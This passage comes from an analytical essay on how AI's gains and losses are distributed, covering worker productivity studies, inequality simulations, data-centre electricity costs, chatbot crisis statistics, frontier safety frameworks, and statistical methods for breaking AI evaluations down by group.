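*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that beginners gained the most from an AI assistant. The study followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced the assistant in stages. With it, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents worked faster and better, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but with a small drop in quality. In the 2023 working paper, the average gain was 14%, and the gain for novices and low-skilled agents was 34%. The researchers suggest that the assistant spreads the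 practices of the most skilled agents to the others.

The call-centre study is compatible with the payroll evidence because it measures the output of people who already have the job. If each novice resolves 34% more issues, about 75 novices can do what 100 did before, and an employer with a fixed number of calls could hire fewer of them. Customer service is also the occupation that Dominski and colleagues single out for its decline in young workers. Higher output does not guarantee higher pay either. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings, even among workers who reported substantial productivity gains.

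Freelancers have no employer to cushion a fall in demand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. If all the writers had earned the same before, the fall in earnings could mean that each lost 5.2%, or that one in 19 lost all their earnings. The report also cites research that found a sharp drop in demand for writing and translation and a 24% rise in demand for machine-learning programming, but the new work is little help to translators who cannot program.

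### Wages, wealth and the Gini coefficient

So far, the losses have fallen on people who are young or badly paid. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an IMF working paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), starts from the fact that AI can do much well-paid work. In British survey data on 28,588 workers, about 60% of people near the top of the income distribution (the 90th percentile) worked in exposed occupations, compared with 15% near the bottom (the 10th). Rockall and colleagues then simulated the spread of AI on a scale similar to earlier automation. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 100 when one person has everything.

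| Simulated change, in points | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.73 | +7.18 |
| Earlier automation of routine work | +2.05 | +6.89 |

Wage inequality falls because AI takes over some of high earners' tasks, which lowers their wages, while higher productivity raises wages at the bottom. Wealth inequality rises because returns on capital go up and high earners own more capital. Many high earners would lose wages as employees but gain as shareholders, though those with no savings would only lose wages.

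The fall in wage inequality depends on AI replacing well-paid workers. When Rockall and colleagues allowed AI to make these workers more productive as well, high wages fell by less, and low wages rose by less or fell. In a version of their model where firms choose how much AI to adopt, redistribution through a 15% tax on capital lowered the wealth Gini by 3.7 points but cut output by 26.9%.

A Gini coefficient is also an aggregate metric, and it detects concentrated losses poorly. In version B of the 1,000-person case, where everyone starts with $60,000, the deployment raises the income Gini from 0 to only about 0.13 points, even though ten people each lose $8,000. In the IMF simulation, part of the "improvement" in wage inequality comes from people losing income.

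### Who pays for data centres

AI can also impose costs on people who have nothing to do with it, for instance through their electricity bills. Data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024, but Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that new demand from data centres lowered the average household's rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024.

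The reason is fixed costs. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), or 10 cents per kWh. If a data centre buys another 250 million kWh and needs no new equipment, the fixed cost falls to 8 cents per kWh. If the data centre also needs new lines and power stations costing $50 million a year, it rises to 12 cents.

A simple comparison of states would be misleading, because companies may build data centres where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used an *instrument*, a variable that predicts where data centres went but should not affect electricity prices in any other way. They chose the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947, and controlled for population and economic output. But highways may also affect prices by attracting factories and warehouses, which share the fixed costs as data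 centres do. The instrument is also rather weak, with an F-statistic of 7.8, below the usual rule of thumb of 10, though a test designed for weak instruments still rejects a price increase. Two of the three authors work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry.

Watten and colleagues warn that limits on supply could reverse the effect. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled such a future for Texas, with all 371 announced data centres running by 2030. In their main case, households pay 1.64 cents more per kWh. About two thirds of this comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from charges for new transmission. The increase would be 0.92 cents if developers could build gas plants beside the data centres, and 1.87 cents if data centres did not share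 the cost of transmission. Some of the announced projects may never open, but even half the load would still raise the wholesale part by 0.71 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for the full load.

The two results are compatible because one describes a past when grids had spare capacity and the other describes a future when they don't. PJM, the grid that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, may already lack spare capacity. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that data centres were the main cause of the record rise in its 2025/26 capacity prices, which generators receive for being available when needed.

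For a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month, an extra 1.64 cents per kWh comes to $16.40 a month over the model's May-to-October season. That matters to a poor household, but it is a small loss spread over millions of people, much like the $100 lost by each of the 800 people. People who live next to a data centre are more likely to suffer a concentrated loss. Watten and colleagues list air pollution, noise and water use among the complaints, and report that roughly 70% of Americans oppose having a data centre near them. An average electricity price doesn't reflect any of this. New jobs and tax revenue would count as benefits, but a county could gain both while the households nearest the data centre were worse off.

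### Rare crises among many users

Some losses would be severe even if they reached only a tiny share of users. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of crisis. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though some people fall into more than one of these groups. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*. Hence

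0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week

with signs of suicidal planning, and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. The weekly figure does not give a yearly one. If the same people appeared every week, the year's total would be 1.2 million, and if they were different people each time, it would be 62 million.

Small rates are also hard to measure. Suppose the true rate were 0.05%, or 400,000 people, and OpenAI's software found all of them but wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users. It would flag about 800,000 people by mistake, and the measured rate would be 0.15%. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives. Its software presumably misses some people too, which would lower the measured rate.

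Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. People have such crises without chatbots, and some of them turn to ChatGPT because they are already in one. The number of crises that the product causes is

N × (p₁ − p₀),

where N is the number of users, p₁ is the rate among them, and p₀ is the rate that the same people would have had without it. OpenAI's figures are estimates of p₁. If p₀ were 0.14%, ChatGPT would account for an extra 80,000 people in crisis each week. If it were 0.16%, ChatGPT would be keeping 80,000 people out of one. A hundredth of a percentage point in either direction decides whether the product does harm on a large scale or good, and counting users in distress cannot settle which.

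ChatGPT's responses bear more directly on the question of harm. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated graders scored its updated model as 91% compliant with the behaviour it wanted, up from 77%. OpenAI chose the test cases for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% should not be applied to 1.2 million people. It estimated that unsatisfactory responses in real conversations had fallen by 65%, but did not say how many remained.

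The consumer surplus estimate could even count this kind of harm as a gain, since someone dependent on a chatbot might demand $500 to give it up for a month.

### Shown, disputed or unmeasured

The grades below apply to the evidence on each channel, and the last column gives the kind of study that could change them.

| Channel | Grade | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer young workers in exposed American jobs | Gap shown; AI's role disputed; loss per person unmeasured | Employers' hiring decisions linked to their use of AI, and records that follow the applicants they reject |
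| Lower earnings for freelance writers | Average fall shown on one platform; its spread unmeasured | Earnings of individual writers over several years |
| Greater wealth inequality | Unmeasured; the IMF figures are simulations | Data on who owns the assets that gain from AI |
| Higher household electricity prices | Disputed | Bills in regions where supply is already short |
| Crises that chatbots cause | Unmeasured by prevalence figures | Comparisons of similar people with and without access |

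## What AI companies' release assessments count

Before releasing a model, a company could check who might suffer losses like these. The natural place for this check is its *frontier safety framework*, a published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

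When deciding whether to release a model, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta look for ways it could contribute to a catastrophe and rely on safeguards to reduce that danger. Their frameworks do not add up gains and losses. Most concentrated losses are too small or of the wrong kind to be included in the assessment, so they are never weighed against larger gains.

### How benefits enter the decision

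Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, staff describe each new model's intended uses, anticipated benefits, expected capabilities, computing needs and planned form of release. At this stage, they use the description, including the anticipated benefits, to choose a group of comparable models, which helps them anticipate the new model's risks.

Meta also explains why it does not quantify benefits. Benefits and risks emerge at different times, and the value of scientific research is very hard to measure. Even when there is a figure for revenue or productivity, deciding how much the gain matters to society still involves "an element of subjective judgement". Hicks made much the same point about weights, but Meta proposes no weights.

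Meta's risk thresholds do not take benefits into account. If releasing a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, Meta rates it as high risk and will release it only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Suppose a model had expected benefits of $500 billion and an expected cost of $200 billion from a possible biological attack. Releasing it would have a net expected benefit of $300 billion, but Meta's rule would block release until safeguards had reduced the risk. OpenAI has a similar rule. Benefits can still influence which safeguards Meta chooses, since it wants ones that keep the model useful.

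Anthropic's wording comes closer to a comparison of total benefits and costs. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, the company says it aims to ensure "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" from the perspective of the world at large. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models, where it must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why.

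The first of these reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February. Anthropic rated the risk from each of four threats as low or very low, and concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It gave no figure for the costs or the benefits. The benefits it lists depend on its being one of the leading AI companies, and include discounts of 70 to 75% for nonprofits, research tools that over 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, safety methods that other developers can copy, and advice to policymakers. The list leaves out consumer surplus and working time saved because Anthropic deliberately concentrates on what it adds beyond the rest of the industry.

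This test counts small benefits, but the only harms it counts are catastrophic risks. A discount that may save a charity only a few thousand dollars is included, while an illustrator's lost income is not. As long as Anthropic rates the catastrophic risks as low, the test is easy to pass and leaving out other harms makes little difference. Anthropic expects the benefits section to become "more load-bearing" if the risks rise, and the omission would then be harder to defend. The company has since applied the test again and, according to Webull, reported that its newer models still pass.

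### How large a harm has to be

OpenAI is unusual in putting numbers on the harm it wants to prevent. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach. At $8,000 each, as in the 1,000-person case, the number of losers needed to reach $200 billion is

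$200 billion / $8,000 = 25 million people.

Elon Musk's company xAI uses a lower figure of $1 billion. The combined losses of 125,000 people with such losses would reach that figure, but xAI counts only damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

OpenAI also considers more than the size of a harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Meta applies four similar criteria. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31%, a loss many times larger than OpenAI's dollar figure. But that loss would probably fail the last criterion at both companies, because it would build up over several years and governments could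 offset it with transfers.

Meta's version of that criterion requires that the harm be felt immediately, or be inevitable because there are no "feasible measures to remediate" it. If the winners from a release could compensate the losers, the loss is remediable, and Meta's framework leaves it out whether or not anyone is compensated. The framework therefore shares the most disputed feature of the Kaldor–Hicks test, although it doesn't total gains and losses in dollars. Meta acknowledges that harms that unfold gradually or can be partly remedied are serious, and assigns them to other safety processes.

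Anthropic chooses which threats to study partly by their *expected damages*, meaning the probability of each possible harm times its size, summed over all the harms:

D = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ.

Here pᵢ is the probability of harm i and hᵢ is its size, so a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster has expected damages of $1 million. Anthropic sometimes roughly estimates this sum and otherwise reasons informally. Google DeepMind also uses expected harm, to define when a model gives too much help to someone building a weapon. Expected damages are a sensible way to decide where a limited number of safety researchers should work. But they are an aggregate metric, applied only to harms, and cannot distinguish a concentrated loss from the same total spread over many people. A certain loss of $8,000 by each of ten people and a certain loss of $10 by each of 8,000 people both come to $80,000.

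The frameworks describe the people who might cause harm in much more detail than the people who would suffer it. Anthropic distinguishes attackers with an undergraduate science degree from teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and Meta sorts attackers by skill. Meta's closest example of a concentrated loss is a scenario in which AI runs long scams on a large scale, causing "significant financial loss to individuals or organizations". Such a scam can take a victim's life savings, but Meta does not define "significant", and the scenario requires AI to expand the scams greatly.

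| Company | Is a total benefit computed? | Is harm measured by its overall scale? | Are affected groups named? | Can a loss to a few stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, but it judges whether benefits justify risks | Yes: existential threats, or destabilised global systems | No | Not under the policy |
| OpenAI | No | Yes: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Not under the framework |
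| Google DeepMind | No | Yes: "severe harm", without a definition | No | Not under the framework |
| Meta | No, but it lists anticipated benefits | Yes: large-scale, devastating effects | Only victims of fraud, in general terms | Not under the framework, though Meta may consider other factors |

The table describes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in which the company sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment.

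Other companies' frameworks include harms to particular groups. METR lists "unlawful discrimination at-scale" among the risks in NVIDIA's framework, and illegal discriminatory outcomes among those in Cohere's. These categories would cover the ten losers only if those people had lost out because of a trait such as race or sex, but the categories show that a framework can include a harm defined by who bears it.

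### Tests outside the frameworks

The four companies also study harms short of catastrophe, separately from any assessment the law requires. Anthropic has teams working on suicide and self-harm, user delusions, political bias and the effects of AI on jobs. It keeps this work out of its Risk Reports because it thinks close attention to a few threats produces better safeguards than thin coverage of many. When OpenAI published its estimates of users in crisis in 2025, it also announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models.

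Tests like OpenAI's could delay a release over harm to a small share of users, which the Preparedness Framework would not do. But they usually produce a rate, such as ChatGPT's 91% on difficult conversations, which does not show whether the failures fall mostly on one kind of user. Anthropic does research on jobs, but its scaling policy does not name any finding about employment that would delay a release.

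### How much discretion remains

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from any framework on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

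The companies explained who decides on a release more clearly than how much risk they accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored 75% for their decision procedures, but every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance. None expressed that tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Almost none had committed to seeking outside guidance or public input on it, so the people who would bear a risk generally have no formal say in how much is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues also found that the companies often qualified important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

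These scores measure what companies have promised in writing about preparing for catastrophes, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The assessment suggests that a framework should cover cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Cohere came last, with 8%, even though it is one of the two companies that list discrimination as a risk. A high score would not mean that a company checks for concentrated losses.

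Anthropic and Meta have rewritten their frameworks since the assessment. Meta previously rated a model as high risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. It has lowered that bar, but it has also changed its response to a high-risk rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

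The same reasoning appears in Anthropic's *marginal risk analysis*, which considers how much risk a company adds, given the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway. Anthropic does not apply it to job losses, but they can illustrate how it works. Suppose three companies are about to release similar translation systems, and any one of the systems would cost the same ten translators $8,000 each. Each company's marginal contribution is zero because the other two releases would cause the same loss without it. The translators still lose $80,000 in total, and no company's assessment includes that loss. Anthropic guards against this problem for catastrophic risks by also estimating the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. If marginal analysis plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body,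 must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

Outside reviewers can challenge these judgements. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and expected the company to revise the public version as METR's updated review anticipated. Such reviews mostly test the reasoning about risks that a company has already chosen to assess, and they are still largely optional. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust may request a review but had not done so for the August 2026 report.

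Discretion can also protect the people who would lose from a release. Meta says its final decisions "may also consider additional factors" beyond the framework, so it could hold a model back because a few thousand people would lose their livelihoods. It has not committed to doing so, or to disclosing whether it considered such losses.

### Rules for a model's own decisions

Companies also write rules for how a model should weigh harm when it answers a request. Anthropic's are in Claude's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh several factors, including the probability of harm, how severe and reversible the harm would be, "how many individuals are affected", how much Claude's help adds, and whether the people at risk have consented. A longer list of values in the document includes fairness, equality, the safety of vulnerable groups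 and the benefits of innovation.

These factors are better suited to assessing concentrated losses than anything in Anthropic's scaling policy. A model that considers severity as well as the number of people affected can distinguish ten losses of $8,000 from 8,000 losses of $10. Reversibility matters too, since a person with savings may recover from a loss that would force someone else out of their home. But Anthropic gives no weights, so the constitution leaves Claude to judge whether the ten large losses are worse than the 8,000 small ones.

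The constitution also contains a method that resembles an aggregate metric. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and choose the response policy that would be best overall. If an answer would slightly help 990 of 1,000 senders and lead the other ten to harm someone, Claude would have to consider all 1,000 together. Anthropic limits this aggregation in extreme cases, where a request is dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. For harms between trivial and extreme, Claude has to decide how much severe harm to a few people should count.

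OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, relies more on an order of authority, in which OpenAI's rules override developers' instructions, and those override users' instructions. OpenAI wants its models to be helpful while minimising harm, and not to discriminate on the basis of protected traits. It also prohibits using them for targeted or large-scale exclusion. A model could follow all these rules about how people should be treated while its release left some people much worse off. Meta has also committed to publishing a model spec and testing how well its models follow it.

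The constitution and the Model Spec apply to what a model does after its developer has decided to train and release it. Claude can refuse to help a user cheat a translator, but it does not decide whether to sell a cheaper version of Claude that would take the translator's clients.

### Leaving distribution to governments

AI companies have good reason to leave the distribution of economic gains and losses to governments. Only governments can tax and transfer on the scale that Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would require. They also have a mandate that companies lack. Few people would want the head of an AI company to decide whether a translator's income matters more than cheaper translation for a hospital's patients. Employers, not developers, decide whether to use a model to help their staff or replace them, so a developer may not be able to predict who will lose. If it held its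 model back, a competitor could release a similar one and the same people would lose their jobs.

In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because its risks did not meet the company's criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that many aspects of the problem need a response from society, but wrote that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook".

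That reply is stronger for economic losses, because a company can report a likely loss without deciding what should be done about it. Before a release, the developer knows better than any government what its model can do, and it may have usage data from earlier models. A government that relies only on employment statistics will learn of the losses late, and the statistics may not identify the people affected. A company needs no democratic mandate or power to tax to publish an estimate. The estimate would have some value even if a competitor were about to release a similar model, since the government would still need the information.

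Anthropic has already gone further than reporting losses for one group, people whose electricity prices rise because of its data centres. It has committed to covering those increases, as well as the cost of the transmission lines and substations the data centres need, and it thinks the whole industry should do the same. These losses are unusually easy to trace because they appear on household bills and each data centre has an identifiable owner. A graduate whom nobody hires cannot show which company's model was responsible. Anthropic could still estimate losses by occupation without such proof. It has taken a step in that direction by calculating which tasks would remain for travel agents and property managers, and it could publish a version of that calculation with each major release.

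## Breaking results down by group

An estimate of losses by occupation would be one kind of *disaggregated evaluation*, in which an evaluator measures a system's results separately for each group of people and reports them side by side. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) compares this to the US Food and Drug Administration's rule requiring clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

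The best-known example in AI is Gender Shades, a 2018 study of three commercial systems that classified people's gender from photographs. The systems made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or people with darker skin overall. According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up research found that the study led the companies to address these gaps, and one of them later stopped developing face-based AI. Publishing a breakdown can therefore change what companies do, even if it doesn't oblige them to respond.

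### From one average to several rates

The evaluator first chooses the groups, the outcome to measure and the baseline for comparison, then measures the outcome in each group and compares the results. Suppose a system fails 20% of the time for 1% of its users and 2% of the time for everyone else. The average failure rate is

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.18%.

If the small group had the same failure rate as everyone else, the average would be 2%. A failure rate ten times as high for one user in a hundred raises that average by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

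The average failure rate is the sum of sᵢrᵢ over all groups, where sᵢ is a group's share of users and rᵢ is its failure rate, so the largest groups have the most weight. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) applies this point to simulated survey respondents and adds that an average can be right while the figure for every group is wrong. Suppose a population is half young and half old, and 30% of the young people and 70% of the old people support a policy. A language model that simulates 50% support in both groups gets the overall figure right but is off by 20 percentage points for each group.

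The baseline can be the overall average or the results for everyone outside the group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the second. The choice hardly matters for a group that makes up 1% of users, because the overall average of 2.18% is close to the other users' 2%. It matters more for a large group, which pulls the average towards its own rate. If 60% of users had a failure rate of 5% and the rest had 2%, the average would be 3.8%. The larger group would be 1.2 percentage points worse than the average but 3 points worse than the other users.

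A gap can also arise because groups use a system for different things. Suppose a system fails on 30% of long documents and 1% of short ones, whoever submits them. If 60% of one group's documents are long, compared with 5% of other users', the group's failure rate is 18.4% and theirs is about 2.5%. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) compares a group's raw results with those of the whole population, reweighted to resemble the group. Here that comparison would show no gap, so the developer would know that document length explains the difference and that long documents need work. The raw results are still needed to show who bears the loss, because the group's members face an 18.4% failure rate whatever the cause.

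### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

An evaluator who has picked the right groups and has plenty of data can still miss a loss by measuring the wrong outcome. In the 2010s, American health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients for programmes that gave people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score and automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for enrolment. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) checked the scores against the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

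The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, without using race, and its developers treated that cost as a measure of how much care the patient would need. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Patients whose care cost less got lower scores, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

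An evaluator who broke the results down by race could have reached several different conclusions from the same records:

| What the evaluator compares | Result | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Actual costs at the median score | Black patients $5,147, White patients $4,995 | Little or no bias |
| Black share of those automatically identified, and of the whole sample | 17.7% and 11.9% | Black patients do well |
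| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | Black patients 4.8, White patients 3.8 | Black patients must be sicker to qualify |
| Black share of those automatically identified, before and after correcting for illness | 17.7% and 46.5% | Many Black patients miss out |

The 46.5% comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

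They also trained new algorithms on the same hospital's data to see how much the choice of predicted outcome mattered. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The second algorithm was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first. That is a drawback for a health system that wants to save money, but the difference in who would receive help was much larger.

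Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments and corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Enrolling the patients predicted to be sickest would have raised the share to 29.2%.

A breakdown of AI's economic benefits can have the same problem. Breaking down by occupation Fan and Nguyen's figures for hours saved would show workers' losses only if the breakdown also included earnings or employment.

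### How many people a test needs

Small groups are hard to test. A random sample of 1,000 users would include about ten people from the 1% group in the earlier example. If each of them has a 20% chance of a failure, the chance that the system works for all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. The sample might also happen to include fewer than ten of them, or more. Allowing for that, the chance of seeing no failures in the group is nearly 14%.

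Ten successes would be weak evidence about the group's failure rate, because a system with a true failure rate of 25% would still produce ten successes in a row more than 5% of the time. A single failure would also be weak evidence, since ten users with the ordinary 2% failure rate would have an 18% chance of at least one failure.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tested how group size affects detection by planting the same gap of 0.15 in groups of different sizes. The researchers' method confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and about 95% when it had 120. They recommend publishing each group's size and the smallest gap the test could have found, and treating any group without a confirmed gap as unresolved. If a company reported "no significant difference" for a group of five, the result would reflect the small sample more than how the system treats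 that group.

Evaluators usually address this by recruiting more people from the small group than a random sample would contain. If the evaluator tested 200 of them and the system failed 40, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 15% to 26%, compared with about 10% to 37% for six failures among 30 people. A random sample would need about 20,000 users to include 200 from the group. The evaluator can still calculate the overall average by giving the group's result a weight of 1%.

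Some groups are too small even for this. For these, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests looking at other evidence, including which information the system uses and how a person's group membership could affect the outcome. For example, the records on health spending could have raised suspicions about the health-risk algorithm before anyone compared scores.

### Overlapping groups and false alarms

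Gender Shades found its largest errors in a group defined by two characteristics. Each additional characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Six ethnic groups, two genders, five age bands and four types of insurance make 240 combinations, and a sample of 1,000 people would have an average of about four people in each.

*Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) tested a model that uses records from MIMIC-IV, a large hospital database, to predict patients' deaths. The test data contained 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance, with between 9 and 817 patients in each and a median of 45.5. Breaking the results down by one characteristic at a time concealed differences between these combinations, including the relatively high number of deaths in some of them.

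One of the most important measures for a model like this is *sensitivity*, the share of patients who died whom the model had flagged as high risk. It is calculated only from patients who died, and the median combination had five deaths. If the model flagged four of the five, its sensitivity would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 96%. The researchers therefore limited their main comparison to groups with at least 100 patients and five deaths. This makes the published differences more reliable but leaves out the groups where a serious problem would be hardest to notice.

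Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, since some will look worse by chance. With a 5% risk of a false alarm in each of 30 independent tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted risk of a false positive by the number of tests. With 30 groups, the threshold for each test falls from 5% to about 0.17%.

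The correction guards against false alarms but makes real losses harder to confirm. To show that the 1% group's failure rate is above 2%, the evaluator would need two failures among the ten people from that group without the correction and three with it. A group with a true failure rate of 20% has a 62% chance of reaching two failures but only a 32% chance of reaching three, so the correction would cut the chance of detecting this loss roughly in half.

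Evaluators can address this problem by searching first and confirming later. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible gaps, from confirmatory ones, which test a clear hypothesis under careful controls. An evaluator could search hundreds of groups, pick the two or three most worrying, and recruit new people from those groups for a second test. With only three tests, the Bonferroni threshold would be 1.7%, and two failures in ten would again be enough to meet it. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, ranks groups by both the size of the gap and the statistical evidence for it to select which to display. Ranking by statistical evidence alone would favour large groups with small gaps over small groups with large ones.

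Most well-known disaggregated evaluations were exploratory, according to Barocas and colleagues, because confirmatory ones are difficult to design. An exploratory result may be enough to justify delaying a release while the company runs a second test. Waiting for certainty before acting would leave the people in the small group bearing the risk.

### Losers spread across groups, and losers outside the data

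A breakdown can also be precise in every group and still miss a concentrated loss. Divide the 1,000 people from the original case into ten regions of 100, with one of the ten losers in each. The total for every region is

99 × $100 − $8,000 = +$1,900,

or $19 per person, the same as the national average. A breakdown by region would show ten regions that all gained. A breakdown by occupation would reveal the loss if all ten losers were translators, but somebody would have to think of checking occupation first.

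The evaluator could instead report the spread of results within each group, such as the number of people who lost more than $1,000. That would reveal one loser per region without anyone having to guess what the losers had in common. But it requires a record of each person's gain or loss, and companies more often have records of their system's performance.

Performance data also cover only the people who reach the system. A face-identification system can identify a face only after another program has detected it. Barocas and colleagues warn that a test restricted to detected faces will miss every detection failure. Similarly, no breakdown of a translation tool's errors would include a translator who lost her clients to it. An evaluator would need tax or payroll records, or a survey of translators, to find her.

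Part of the answer is to test a system where people use it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of face recognition at a workplace entrance, where lighting, people's behaviour and the operator's decisions all affect who gets in. A laboratory test on photographs would leave these factors out. But during a test in real use, some people may suffer the loss before the evaluator finds it, so a company would need to start with a limited release.

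### What laws and company templates require

The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to consider affected groups before they use a high-risk AI system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for certain purposes in credit scoring and insurance must carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. They must also describe how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, and send the results to a public authority.

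None of these organisations has to do so until 2 December 2027, and the questionnaire they will have to fill in is still a draft, open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems in 2026. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives late technical standards as one reason.

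Article 27 covers more than a test of performance, because the people "likely to be affected" need not be users. However, it applies to organisations that use a system, in a limited set of cases, and not to a developer deciding whether to release a general-purpose model. A private company that replaced its translators with a chatbot would generally not have to carry out an assessment. An organisation that does carry one out and finds a large loss to one group may still go ahead under Article 27, which requires it to describe the risk and plan a response. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, may forbid the deployment.

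In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, Mantelero (2026) sets out a method for EU-funded researchers that goes further in avoiding totals. He describes it as aligned with the AI Act, though it is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that assessors rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without using numerical scores or averaging across rights. Better access to a service therefore cannot cancel out a loss of privacy. But the method does not rate effects on different people separately, so whether a severe effect on ten people stands out still depends on how the assessor judges severity when most people are unharmed.

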